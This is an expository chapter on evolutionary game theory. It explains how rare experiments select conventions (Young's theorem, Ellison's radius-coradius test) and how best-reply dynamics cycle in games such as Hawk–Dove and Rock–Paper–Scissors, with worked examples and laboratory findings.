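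His treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much can depend on the exact payoffs. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. After each round, the same two players play again with probability 0.6. Each player either always defects or plays Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects from then on. Over all rounds, Trigger's expected total is 7.5 against itself and 4 against a player who always defects. Always defecting gets 7 against Trigger and 5 against itself.

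The repeated dilemma is thus a stag hunt with D = 0.5 for Trigger and D = 1 for defection, so rare experiments select defection in a large population. Trigger is a strict equilibrium when the chance of another round exceeds one half, but it is risk dominant only when that chance exceeds two thirds. Between those values, cooperation can persist without experiments, but rare experiments lead to defection in the long run.

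### Ties and small populations

If both basins have the same number of states, both jumps need the same number of experiments, so counting experiments cannot select one convention over the other. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the constants are then equal too, because there are equally many ways to choose the experimenters in each direction. As the experimentation rate goes to zero, the share of time the population spends in each convention approaches one half. This happens when the conventions are interchangeable, like driving on the left and driving on the right.

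Ties can also arise from who meets whom. Skyrms describes a group in which everyone hunts only with one central person, the Huntsman, who reconsiders much less often than the others. If everybody hunts hare and the Huntsman switches to stag by chance, the others will probably all follow within two rounds. One experiment by the Huntsman is just as effective in the other direction, so the group hunts stag about half the time, even though hare is risk dominant.

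In a small population, the risk-dominant strategy may not be stochastically stable. Suppose that X earns 10 against X and 0 against Y, while Y earns 5 against X and 4 against Y. X is risk dominant, and players earn more when everyone plays X than when everyone plays Y. But in an evenly split group of ten, an X user can meet four other X users and earns 4.44 on average, whereas a Y user can meet five X users and earns 4.56. The even split therefore leads to Y. Leaving all-Y takes six experiments and leaving all-X takes only five, so all-Y is stochastically stable. With twenty people, leaving all-Y takes ten experiments and leaving all-X takes eleven, so all-X is stochastically stable.

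People compare what the two strategies earn now, without allowing for the effect of their own switch. Stegeman and Rhode (1996), in *A Comment on "Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run Equilibria in Games"*, showed that this can prevent a population from reaching even an equilibrium in dominant strategies. Suppose X pays 10 against X and 1 against Y, while Y pays 9 against X and 0 against Y. X pays 1 more than Y against either strategy. Yet in a group of five with two X users, the X users earn 3.25 on average and the Y users earn 4.5, because each Y user can meet both X users and each X user can meet only one. People switch to Y until everyone uses it and earns nothing. In this game, X users earn more than Y users only in groups of more than ten.

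Sandholm (1998), in *Simple and Clever Decision Rules for a Model of Evolution*, removes both problems by having players compare their current payoff with what they would get if they alone switched. In the group of ten, a Y user at the even split would then expect 5.56 from switching to X, because five of the nine other players use X, and the group moves to X.

Under this rule, a risk dominant convention is stochastically stable in a population of any size. No other convention is stochastically stable if the number of players is odd, but both are if it is even and the threshold share is within 1/(2(N − 1)) of one half. Players have to know the payoffs, the size of the population and how many use each strategy, whereas the original comparison only requires them to notice who is doing better.

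## Three or more conventions

When there are three or more conventions, the path out of one that requires the fewest experiments may pass through another, and experimenters may tip the population towards a strategy they are not using themselves. *The Evolution of Conventions* contains a theorem that handles both complications. It also shows that stochastic stability and risk dominance, which nearly coincide when two players have two strategies each, can select different conventions in larger games.

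### Young's theorem

Young's theorem treats each recurrent class of the process without experiments as a single node. The resistance of an arrow from one class to another is the number of experiments needed to make that move. The stochastic potential of a class is the lowest total resistance of any tree that leads to it from all the other classes. As *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) states the result, a state is stochastically stable if and only if it belongs to a recurrent class with the lowest stochastic potential.

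*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) explains the potential as an exponent. If a class's potential is three above the lowest, the share of time spent in that class shrinks roughly like ε³ as the experimentation rate ε falls.

Young's theorem uses much smaller trees than the Freidlin–Wentzell method, which builds trees on individual states. With a hundred people and three strategies, there are 5,151 possible head counts, and each Freidlin–Wentzell tree must connect all of them. If only three of those head counts are absorbing and there are no other recurrent classes, Young's theorem uses nine trees, each with three nodes.

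The reduction works because movement towards a class and within it needs no experiments. Once a tree connects the classes, we can attach every remaining state by following the adjustment that would happen anyway, which adds no experiments. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that if a class is a cycle, any of its states can represent it, because they can all reach each other without experiments.

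A tree of individual states can never have lower total resistance than the best tree of recurrent classes, though this direction is less obvious. Suppose that the paths out of two conventions meet at some state and then share a high-resistance arrow. That arrow counts once in the tree of states, but it would count twice in a tree of classes if both paths used it. However, the state where they meet has a zero-resistance path into some recurrent class. If that class has its own route to the root, both paths can end there, and neither needs the high-resistance arrow. If the class is one of the two conventions, the other convention's path can lead to it with no added resistance and stop there, so the arrow counts only once, as part of the first convention's way out.

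*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* points out that the theorem holds as long as experiments allow every state to eventually lead to every other. When there are too many classes to list the trees by hand, an algorithm can find the minimum-weight tree in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes, according to *Stable states of perturbed Markov chains* (2015).

### A game with three conventions

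Suppose that a large population plays a game with these payoffs for the person choosing the row:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Play 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Play 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each of the three strategies is the only best reply to itself, so there are three conventions. If every player chooses a best reply to the number of players who used each strategy in the previous period, play reaches a convention in one step, unless two strategies tie for best reply.

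Convention 3 looks the most likely to prevail, because it pays the most and is risk dominant against each of the others taken alone. If people could choose only between 2 and 3, two fifths of the population would have to experiment to upset convention 2, and three fifths to upset convention 3. If they could choose only between 1 and 3, it would take three sevenths to upset convention 1 and four sevenths to upset convention 3.

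With all three strategies available, the cheapest jumps between conventions are the following, as shares of the population.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 1 | – | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Convention 2 | 7/8 | – | 2/5 |
| Convention 3 | 5/6 | 3/8 | – |

Suppose the population is in convention 1 and a share s experiments with strategy 2. Strategy 1 then earns 6 − 6s and strategy 2 earns 5 + 2s, so strategy 2 earns more once s exceeds 1/8. If the population is in convention 2 and a share s experiments with strategy 3, strategy 2 earns 7 − 2s and strategy 3 earns 5 + 3s, so strategy 3 earns more once s exceeds 2/5.

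The jump from convention 3 to convention 2 requires only 3/8 of the population to experiment, because the experimenters play strategy 1. If 40% of the population plays strategy 1 and the rest play strategy 3, strategy 3 earns 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, strategy 1 earns 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and strategy 2 earns 5. Everyone then switches to strategy 2, which nobody was using. If the same 40% had experimented with strategy 2 instead, strategy 3 would have earned 6.8 and strategy 2 only 5.8, so the population would have returned to convention 3.

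Each root has three trees:

| Root | Cheapest tree | Other trees |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 1 | 2→3→1: 2/5 + 5/6 = 1.233 | 3→2→1: 1.250; 2→1 and 3→1: 1.708 |
| Convention 2 | 1→2 and 3→2: 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.500 | 3→1→2: 0.958; 1→3→2: 1.000 |
| Convention 3 | 1→2→3: 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525 | 1→3 and 2→3: 1.025; 2→1→3: 1.500 |

Convention 2 has the lowest stochastic potential, so rare experiments select it. Opolot (2016) uses the same game in *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks* and credits this result to Young's 1993 paper.

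The trees for conventions 2 and 3 both contain the arrow from 1 to 2, so the outcome depends on whether it takes more experiments to go from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 2. In a population of 1,000, going from 2 to 3 takes 401 experiments and going from 3 to 2 takes 376. The difference is only 25, but it makes convention 3's share of time, relative to convention 2's, shrink like ε²⁵ as ε approaches zero.

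### Why a strategy that nobody keeps can decide the result

In convention 3, people who try strategy 1 do badly and give it up in the next period, but while they use it they reduce strategy 3's lead over strategy 2 for everyone else. When everyone uses strategy 3, that lead is 8 − 5 = 3. If a share s of people moves from strategy 3 to strategy 2, the lead falls by 5s, because strategy 3 earns less against strategy 2 than against itself, while strategy 2 earns more. If the same share moves to strategy 1 instead, the lead falls by 8s, because strategy 3 earns nothing against strategy 1, while strategy 2, the safer choice, still earns 5.

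According to Opolot, Kandori and Rob found conditions in 1998 under which a convention that is risk dominant against every other convention is the long-run outcome. One of them, the total bandwagon property, requires every best reply to a mixture of strategies to be one of the strategies in that mixture. This game lacks the property because strategy 2 is the best reply to a 40:60 mixture of strategies 1 and 3.

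A strategy can determine which convention is selected in the long run even if it is never a best reply. Opolot illustrates this with a game in which strategies A and B each do best against themselves. A earns 8 against A and 5 against B, while B earns 5 against A and 8.5 against B. The population leaves convention A only if 6/13 of it, about 46%, experiments. Leaving convention B takes 7/13, about 54%, so rare experiments select B.

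Now add a strategy C that earns 7 against A, 6 against B and 0 against itself. A earns 7 against C, and B earns 0. C is strictly dominated because playing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns more whatever the other person does, so no one who best-replies would ever play C. But if a third of a population in convention B tries C by accident, A becomes the best reply. Upsetting convention B now takes experiments by only 33% of the population, while upsetting convention A still takes 46%, so rare experiments select A.

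Opolot cites a more general result by Kim and Wong (2010), who showed that adding suitable strictly dominated strategies can make any of a game's conventions stochastically stable. Leaving out options that no sensible person would choose may therefore change a model's prediction.

The argument assumes that people experiment with strategy 1, or with C, as readily as with any other strategy. Opolot notes that convention 3 is the long-run outcome of the original game under the logit rule, which makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose. The argument also assumes that everyone responds to the whole population. If people respond only to a few neighbours, and three eighths of one person's neighbours experiment with strategy 1, only that person moves to strategy 2, and the neighbourhood can easily drift back.

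### Radius and coradius

Comparing all the trees is often more work than necessary. In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability*, Ellison (2000) instead used a test that looks at one candidate at a time. Under this test, a convention will prevail if it lasts a long time once established and the population reaches it fairly quickly from anywhere else.

Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, restates the definitions of radius and coradius. The radius R of a convention is the smallest number of experiments that takes the population out of the convention's basin of attraction. The coradius CR is the number of experiments needed to reach the convention from the state where this number is largest. If R is greater than CR, the convention is the only stochastically stable one. If a group of conventions passes the same test, all the stochastically stable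 states are inside the group.

In the three-strategy game, the radius of convention 2 is 2/5, the smallest share of the population that must experiment to move play away from it, in this case to convention 3. Its coradius is 3/8, the share needed to reach it from convention 3, since reaching it from convention 1 takes only 1/8. The radius exceeds the coradius, so convention 2 is stochastically stable, and we can conclude this without finding the minimum-resistance tree for convention 1 or 3.

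With only two conventions, the coradius of one is the radius of the other, so the test is the same as the earlier comparison of basins. The test also covers any strategy that is the only best reply whenever at least half the population uses it. More than half the population must abandon such a convention to upset it, but half adopting it is enough to establish it. Opolot credits Maruta (1997) with proving that rare experiments select these strategies.

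The proof compares the time the process spends in the candidate convention with the time it spends in some other state y. Starting from y, the population's chance of reaching the convention in any short stretch of periods is at least a constant times ε to the power CR. The average time it takes to get there, and so the average time it spends in y on the way, is therefore at most of order (1/ε) to the power CR. Leaving the convention requires R experiments close together, which takes a time of order (1/ε) to the power R. The ratio of the time in y to the time in the convention is therefore at most a constant times ε to the power R − CR, which goes to zero if R is greater than CR.

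The radius also gives a lower bound on a tree's total cost. Every tree has one arrow out of each class except the root, and the cost of each arrow is at least the radius of the class it leaves. The total is therefore at least the sum of the radii of all classes except the root, and this sum is smallest when the root has the largest radius. If the lowest-cost arrows out of the other classes form a tree that leads to that root, the tree meets the bound and no other root can have a lower total. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) describes a test of this kind, the "maxmin" criterion, and notes that in applications such as bargaining it can identify the stable convention without requiring the true cost of every transition.

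### When small steps are faster than a jump

Pairwise comparisons do not always produce a favourite. In another of Opolot's games, which has strategies X, Y and Z, X is risk dominant against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. The payoffs are:

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play X | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Play Y | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Play Z | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If 100 people all respond to the whole population, the exits that take the fewest experiments form a circle. It takes 34 experiments to go from X to Z, 34 from Z to Y, and 43 from Y to X. Removing one of these transitions leaves a tree rooted at the convention where that transition started. The tree rooted at Y takes 68 experiments in total, while the trees rooted at X and Z each take 77. Y is therefore the convention selected when experiments are rare.

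The radius of Y is 43, but its coradius is 58, because a direct jump from X to Y takes 58 experiments and the route through Z takes 34 + 34 = 68. The plain test therefore fails, even though Y is stochastically stable. The test adds the two steps through Z together, which makes that route look harder than the direct jump. But a population that has reached Z can wait there indefinitely for the next 34 experiments. The chance of 34 people experimenting in the same period is far greater than the chance of 58 doing so, and having to wait for 34 twice only doubles the time.

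In the population of six from the previous section, stopping partway required extra experiments because adjustment undid some of the progress. Stopping at another convention preserves that progress.

Ellison's modified coradius, CR*, accounts for this by counting the experiments on each path to the candidate and subtracting the radius of every recurrent class the path passes through on the way. CR* is found by taking the smallest total from each starting state, then the largest of these totals. The path from X through Z to Y has a total of 34 + 34 − 34 = 34, and the path from Z to Y also has a total of 34, so CR* is 34. This is below Y's radius of 43, so Y passes the modified test.

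The subtraction removes all the mistakes needed to move from the intermediate class Z to the next class on the path only if that move is the easiest way out of Z. If another exit takes fewer mistakes, the population will usually take that one first, and the difference between the two exits remains in the total. Norman expresses this as the probability of leaving an intermediate class for the next one on the path, divided by the probability of leaving it at all.

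Even the modified test is only a sufficient condition. Suppose there are three conventions, K, L and M. Going from K to L takes three experiments, from L to M two, and from M to L one. Going from L or M to K takes four, and from K to M directly takes five. A tree rooted at K needs at least five experiments, one rooted at L four, and one rooted at M five, so only L is stochastically stable. But L has a radius of 2 and a modified coradius of 3, so the test does not identify it. Applied to L and M together, the test rules out K, because leaving the pair takes four experiments and reaching it takes three, but it does not show which of the two is stochastically stable.

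*A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* describes cases where Ellison's test identifies nothing and cases where it identifies too large a set. It uses the theory of optimal branchings, the mathematics of minimum-weight trees, to give a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient.

### Plants that give up their fungi

Most plants trade carbon for nutrients with fungi that live on their roots. Some plant lineages have abandoned this arrangement, and some have taken it up again. Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, model the plants as players in a coordination game, assuming that the trade benefits a plant only if enough plants take part. The model holds the fungi's behaviour fixed.

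A plant does better by abstaining when few plants participate and by participating when many do. In a middle range, both choices give the same payoff, so no plant gains by switching. The game therefore has one equilibrium with full participation, one with none, and a series with partial participation.

Suppose there are 100 plants and the middle range runs from 40 to 50 participants. Going directly from full participation to none takes 61 mutations at once, leaving 39 participants. But 50 mutations are enough to reach the edge of the middle range, where each head count is a resting point and one mutation can move the population to the next. The population can then drift down one plant at a time until it drops below 40, when the remaining participants also stop participating. Returning to full participation takes either 51 mutations at once, or 40 to reach the middle range followed by a similar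 drift upward.

Full participation has a radius of 50 and a plain coradius of 51, so the plain test fails. The modified coradius subtracts one for each of the eleven resting points on the way. This lowers it to 40, below the radius, so the test now selects full participation. For other numbers, the same calculation selects full participation if the midpoint of the middle range is below half the population.

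Levin and Loch-Temzelides conclude that if such a condition holds, the population spends most of its time in the symbiosis but occasionally abandons it, usually through a partial state. They compare this with a reconstruction by Maherali and colleagues of the evolution of about 3,000 seed plant species, in which direct transitions between full symbiosis and none were rare. Unlike most other models of why such partnerships break down, theirs does not rely on cheating by one of the partners.

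The match is qualitative, and the partial states depend on the assumption that both strategies have the same payoff throughout the middle range. If participating had even a slightly higher payoff at every point in that range, best replies would move the whole population to full participation without settling in a partial state.

### Two populations that adjust at different speeds

In a single population with two strategies, how fast people adjust does not affect which convention rare experiments select. Kandori, Mailath and Rob found that it can when two populations play against each other. The example of drivers at the narrow bridge shows why.

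Suppose there are 100 uphill and 100 downhill drivers, with the same payoffs as before. Each side prefers the convention in which it goes, and going is the best reply if more than 41.4% of the drivers on the other side yield. Each day, every uphill driver responds to what the downhill drivers did the day before, but only one downhill driver, picked at random, reconsiders.

If the convention is for uphill drivers to yield and 42 downhill drivers yield by mistake on the same day, all the uphill drivers go the next day. As long as the number of yielding downhill drivers does not fall in the meantime, downhill drivers who reconsider from then on find that yielding is best, and the population moves to the opposite convention. For the population to return, 59 downhill drivers have to go by mistake to bring the share who yield below 41.4%.

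Mistakes by uphill drivers hardly matter, because those drivers correct them the next day, before more than one downhill driver has reacted. It therefore takes 42 experiments to leave the convention in which uphill drivers yield and 59 to leave the one in which they go. When experiments are rare, the convention in which uphill drivers go prevails in the long run.

If the downhill drivers all respond every day and the uphill drivers are slow, the same calculation gives the right of way to the downhill drivers, although the payoffs are the same in both cases. The faster side gets the convention it prefers because only the slower side's mistakes last long enough to have an effect, and it takes fewer of those mistakes to make the faster side start going than to make it start yielding.

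## Games where best replies never settle

In the games covered so far, rare experimentation has mostly determined which of several resting points a population reaches in the long run. Some games have no resting point, because whenever a behaviour becomes common, somebody can gain by switching to a different one. Others have both a resting point and a cycle, and the long-run outcome depends on how many people adjust at the same time.

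### Two gates

A town has a North gate and a South gate. Every day, five attackers each pick a gate to attack and five defenders each pick a gate to guard. Attackers and defenders are then paired at random. If the two in a pair chose different gates, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets 0. If they chose the same gate, the payoffs are reversed. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, analyses games of this kind, some of which also reward players for choosing the same gate as others on their side. Without that reward, the game is equivalent to matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

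Suppose everyone best-replies to yesterday's head counts. Attackers go where there were fewer defenders, and defenders go where there were more attackers.

| Day | Attackers | Defenders | Who wants to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | Attackers |
| 2 | South | North | Defenders |
| 3 | South | South | Attackers |
| 4 | North | South | Defenders |

Day 5 is the same as day 1. Each group has an odd number of people, so neither side is ever indifferent. Each of the 36 possible head counts leads to one of these four states by the next day, so the four states together are the only recurrent class.

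There is only one class here, so rare experiments don't select between classes and can only shift the population along its cycle. The cycle falls a day behind if three members of the group due to move stay put by mistake, and skips ahead a day if three members of the other group move by mistake. Smaller slips don't change what anyone does the next day. If each person goes to the wrong gate one day in a hundred, all ten are where the cycle predicts on about 90% of days.

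As with the colours in the fashion game, each state still has a definite share of time, here a quarter. Now suppose the defenders all move together, and on any day when they want to move, the order has a one in three chance of getting through. The attackers still react at once. States in which the attackers want to move last one day, and states in which the defenders want to move last three days on average. The shares become 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8, so the attackers find their gate unguarded on three quarters of days instead of half.

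The timing of replies may affect the share of players at each gate much more than the payoffs do. Suppose the North gate is worth 3 to whoever wins there and the South gate is worth 1. In the game's mixed equilibrium, a quarter of the attackers and three quarters of the defenders are at the North gate, and nobody gains by moving because both gates give each side the same payoff. But if everyone replies at once, the population goes through the same four states as before and each side spends half its time at each gate, so a forecast based on the mixed equilibrium would be wrong for both sides.

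If only one randomly chosen person reconsiders each day, the population can move through all 36 head counts, which again form a single recurrent class. It still never settles, because at every head count somebody would do better at the other gate.

Suppose there are ten people on each side, and that people who are indifferent stay where they are while everyone else replies at once. A population with five attackers and five defenders at each gate is then at rest. But if one attacker experiments by switching gates, all the defenders have a reason to follow, and the population enters a cycle in which defenders chase attackers from gate to gate. To return to the even split, five attackers and five defenders have to go to the wrong gate on the same day. The cycle is stochastically stable and the resting point is not, because reaching the cycle takes one experiment and reaching the resting point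 takes ten.

### Hawks and Doves

A cycle can also beat a resting point that looks much more secure. Suppose that in the Hawk–Dove game, where Hawks fight for a prize and Doves give way, the payoffs are:

| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Play Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Play Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a single population of ten with z Hawks, a Hawk earns (21 − 3z)/9 on average and a Dove earns (9 − z)/9. Both earn 1/3 when there are six Hawks. Hawks earn more than Doves when there are fewer than six Hawks, and less when there are more. The game's mixed equilibrium has half the population playing Hawk, but the balance point in a group of ten is six Hawks because nobody plays against themselves.

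Players adjust towards the balance point from every other state, and the mixture is the game's only evolutionarily stable strategy in Maynard Smith's sense. But if everyone switches to a best reply at once, the population overshoots and alternates forever between ten Hawks and none, like the ten drivers who could not tell who was going uphill. This cycle and the balance point are the two recurrent classes.

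One experiment is enough to leave the balance point, because it changes the number of Hawks to five or seven and everyone reacts. Returning takes four experiments in the same period. When everyone is about to play Hawk, four people must play Dove by mistake, which leaves exactly six Hawks. When everyone is about to play Dove, six would have to play Hawk by mistake. The flip-flop between all-Hawk and all-Dove is therefore the stochastically stable class, and in the limit the population spends half its time in each.

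Suppose each person departs from the best reply one time in a hundred. The population then remains at the balance point, the only state where everyone would be content to stay, for about eleven periods on average, and takes about a million periods to return after leaving. It therefore spends roughly one period in 100,000 there.

### How many people move at once

If only one person reconsiders in each period, the population settles at the balance point, as the drivers did. Experiments push it away only for a while.

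Kandori, Mailath and Rob generalised this in Theorem 5 of their 1993 paper. They called an adjustment rule a contraction if it keeps bringing the population closer to the mixed equilibrium without overshooting. Under such a rule, rare experiments in a large enough population select the balance point, or the two head counts on either side of it if it is not a whole number. *The Evolution of Conflict under Inertia* (Norman, 2003) examines how restrictive this condition is.

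With the same payoffs and eleven people, the balance point is 6.5. The recurrent classes then depend on how many people can switch per period:

| People who can switch per period | Recurrent classes (numbers of Hawks) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 5 and 7; 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 4 and 7; 5 and 8; 6 and 9 |
| 5 | 2 and 7; 3 and 8; 4 and 9; 5 and 10; 6 and 11 |
| 11 | 0 and 11 |

In each class, the population alternates between the two head counts. Where a row has several classes, one experiment can take the population from any class to a neighbouring one, so all of them are stochastically stable. The prediction becomes less definite even when only two people can switch together. As more people can switch together, the number of classes eventually falls again, until only the swing between no Hawks and eleven Hawks is left.

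Letting only a fixed fraction of those who want to switch do so each period does little to keep the population at the mixture. According to Norman, it works only if the fraction is at most about 2/N, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 100, when 50 people want to switch, only one of them may do so. Kandori and his co-authors interpret their condition as an assumption that periods are so short that only a small part of the population can react in each one.

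As with the drivers, the flip-flop depends on everyone adjusting at the same time. Norman mentions a 1997 model by Oechssler in which each player independently gets a chance to adjust with some fixed probability every period, and play eventually converges to the mixture. The ten Hawks and Doves show why. If all ten are Doves and each has an even chance of reconsidering, exactly six reconsider with a probability of about 21%, which brings the population to the balance point. From all-Hawk, exactly four reconsider with the same probability. The population therefore leaves the flip-flop sooner or later without any experiment, which means it is no longer a recurrent class.

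The chase between the two gates never settles, however the moves are timed, because with five people on each side no head count leaves everyone content. One can test whether a predicted cycle is an artefact of the model by letting people reconsider at random times and checking whether the cycle survives.

### When switching is costly

The swings can continue even though switching usually takes some effort. Suppose that in the group of ten, people switch only if the other strategy currently earns at least half a point more than their own. There are then five resting points instead of one, because the payoffs differ by less than half a point whenever there are four to eight Hawks. But from ten Hawks or none, the gain is still large enough for everyone to switch.

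Leaving the flip-flop now takes only two experiments, because eight Hawks is a resting point. Leaving each resting point in turn takes one. A tree that leads to the flip-flop has five arrows of one experiment each, for a total of 5. A tree that leads to one of the resting points has four such arrows plus the two-experiment arrow out of the flip-flop, for a total of 6. Rare experiments therefore still select the flip-flop, but by a smaller margin than before.

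Norman found that a fixed switching cost weakens the condition on the speed of adjustment but does not remove it. The cost also makes the prediction vaguer, because when adjustment is slow enough, all the resting points around the mixture are stochastically stable. In his second model, which gives a clearer answer, every player draws a new switching cost each period. The cost is usually positive but occasionally negative, for instance because the player feels like doing something different. These negative draws replace experiments, and become rare as the spread of the distribution shrinks to zero.

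Even if everyone can reconsider in every period, there is then a threshold for the average switching cost. The population ends up alternating between all-Hawk and all-Dove if the average is below the threshold, and at the mixture if it is above. A higher average cost widens the band of resting points, making it easier to reach, and makes every move away from the mixture less likely. The alternation continues only if the whole population switches in every period, so a few people who find the cost too high can break the pattern. The result holds for the normal, logistic and several other common distributions. Norman could not calculate the exact threshold, but he proved that it lies below the largest gain anyone could make by switching.

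People in a laboratory behave as the slow version of the model predicts, at least when they can act at any moment. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), people played a Hawk–Dove game for 120-second periods, earning money continuously at a rate that depended on current choices. When all players belonged to one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same players faced a separate population, they moved towards the unequal equilibrium in which one side plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. A whole group rarely moves at the same instant in continuous time, so the experiment does not test what people would do if they all had to choose together.

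### Rock–Paper–Scissors and Shapley's triangle

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, every strategy loses to another one, so no uniform population can be at rest. If everyone switches at the same time to the best reply to the previous period, the population cycles forever from Paper to Scissors to Rock, spending a third of the time on each, whatever the exact payoffs are. In *Cycles versus equilibrium in evolutionary games* (2010), Norman found that in games of this type the population ends up at a mixture when switching costs are high and in a cycle when they are low. People who imitate each other can also cycle, as rare mutants carry a uniform population from one strategy to the next.

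When adjustment is slow, the payoffs matter a great deal. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) compare two versions of the game that look almost the same in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*. In the version below, a player loses more from a defeat than they gain from a win.

| | Other plays Rock | Other plays Paper | Other plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Play Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
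| Play Scissors | −3 | 1 | 0 |

In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the mixed equilibrium is 28% Rock, 31% Paper and 41% Scissors, and everybody earns −0.53. In the other, a win pays 2 or 3 and a loss costs 1. Its mixed equilibrium is 41% Rock, 31% Paper and 28% Scissors, and everybody earns +0.53.

In the best-response dynamics, a small share of a large population switches to the current best reply in every short interval. As more people join the best reply, its payoff moves towards zero, which is what it earns against itself because a tie pays nothing. The same happens after each change of best reply, so the best available payoff keeps moving towards zero.

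If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the best available payoff reaches its minimum of 0.53 only at the mixed equilibrium. This payoff falls over time, so the population approaches the equilibrium. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the best payoff at the equilibrium is −0.53. When a population starts close to the equilibrium, this payoff rises towards zero and the population moves away. It ends up on a triangle where the best payoff is exactly zero. The triangle is named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 published the first game in which a natural learning process never reaches the equilibrium.

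The triangle has corners at these mixtures:

| Corner | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Everyone now switches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% | Paper |
| 2 | 22% | 67% | 11% | Scissors |
| 3 | 8% | 23% | 69% | Rock |

One can work out the average over a full round by hand. Between corners 1 and 2, people switch to Paper, and the share not playing it falls from 90% to 33% at a constant proportional rate. This takes ln(0.90/0.333) ≈ 0.99 units of time. The switch to Scissors takes 1.06 units and the switch to Rock takes 0.84. Dividing each time by the total gives 29% Rock, 34% Paper and 37% Scissors. Benaïm and colleagues call this point the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

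The TASP is so close to the equilibrium of 28%, 31% and 41% that someone who saw only averages could easily conclude that the population had settled. Benaïm and colleagues think this explains why average prices in experiments on price competition looked much like the mixed equilibrium, although learning models implied that the equilibrium was unstable. A later analysis of one of those experiments found clear cycles in the prices.

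The equilibrium can also be far from average play over time. One example adds a fourth strategy, "Dumb", to a version of the game in which a win earns 1 and a loss earns −3. Each of the original strategies earns 0.1 against Dumb, while Dumb earns −0.1 against each of them and 0 against itself. In the equilibrium, 85% of the population plays Dumb. But from almost any starting point, the three original strategies become unequally common, Dumb stops being a best reply, and people give it up. The population then cycles around a triangle on which nobody plays Dumb, and each of the other strategies has an average share of one third over time.

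Whether average play converges depends on how people form their beliefs. In Shapley's version, each player best-replies to the average of everything that opponents have ever done. As the record grows, each new observation counts for less, so each cycle takes longer than the last and the average never settles. If people give more weight to recent play, as they do in many experiments, the cycles keep a constant length. The average then converges to a point that gets closer to the TASP as the extra weight on recent play shrinks. Players also earn more than they would in equilibrium, about 0 instead of −0.53, because they all hold the same beliefs, choose the same strategy and tie.

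### Which cycles last

Rock–Paper–Scissors has only one cycle of best replies, but larger games can have many, and small disturbances may push a population out of some of them for good. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for whether a particular cycle survives such disturbances in games with any number of players.

The simplest result uses a game's preference graph, which is like the best-reply graph but has an arrow for every change that one player can make alone without lowering their own payoff. A cycle in this graph is stable if it has more than four steps and no arrows lead out of it.

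A game that Jordan published in 1993 has such a cycle. It can be described with three friends who each wear a red or a blue hat. Ann wants the same colour as Bob, Bob wants the same colour as Cara, and Cara wants a different colour from Ann. If all three wear red, Cara switches to blue, then Bob does, and then Ann does. Now all three wear blue, and they switch back to red in the same order. At each of the six steps, exactly one of them wants to change, so no arrow leads out of the cycle. In the other two combinations, Bob's hat differs from both of the others. All three friends then want to change, and any single change puts them on the cycle.

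Cycles with four steps are an exception. Best replies also never lead out of the chase between the gates, but if both large groups adjust gradually, each round is a little smaller than the last and the population spirals in towards an even split. The permanent four-day cycle therefore comes from abrupt adjustment. In a finite population where people reconsider one at a time, they never stop switching gates, but the population may stay close to the even split.

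A cycle with arrows leading out may or may not be stable. Biggar and Papadimitriou test this with a matrix that describes how one trip round the cycle changes the players' position. Its eigenvalues show whether small deviations die out. The test runs in polynomial time, although finding a candidate cycle may be much harder. Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a cycle is stable under the best-response dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamics, so the prediction depends less on exactly how people adjust.

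### Cycles in the laboratory

Early experiments found little sign of these cycles. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found only three previous studies of such games with human players. In their own 2010 experiment, twelve people per session played a game with a "Dumb" strategy in random pairs for 80 periods or more. The results were noisy, and under the most favourable conditions the TASP predicted average play only slightly better than the equilibrium did. Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy ran 30 sessions in which eight people played 100 periods. The payoff was −1 for a loss and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win, depending on the session. Play was further from equilibrium when the payoff for a win was 0.1, the case in which theory predicts the most instability. Neither study reported cycles. A 2006 experiment by Engle-Warnick and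 Hopkins did find some, but each player faced the same partner throughout, so its results are less informative about large populations.

In all the studies with changing or multiple opponents, everyone had to choose at the same time in each period. Cason and colleagues suspected that this could hide the cycles, so they let people change strategy at any moment. Participants in groups of eight played against their group's average for 180 seconds at a time. Each player chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle, which was coloured to show how much every possible mixture would currently earn. In the "slow" condition, a player's actual mixture moved gradually towards the chosen point, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. In the "instant" condition, it moved there at once. Two further conditions divided the 180 seconds into 20 rounds, as in the older experiments.

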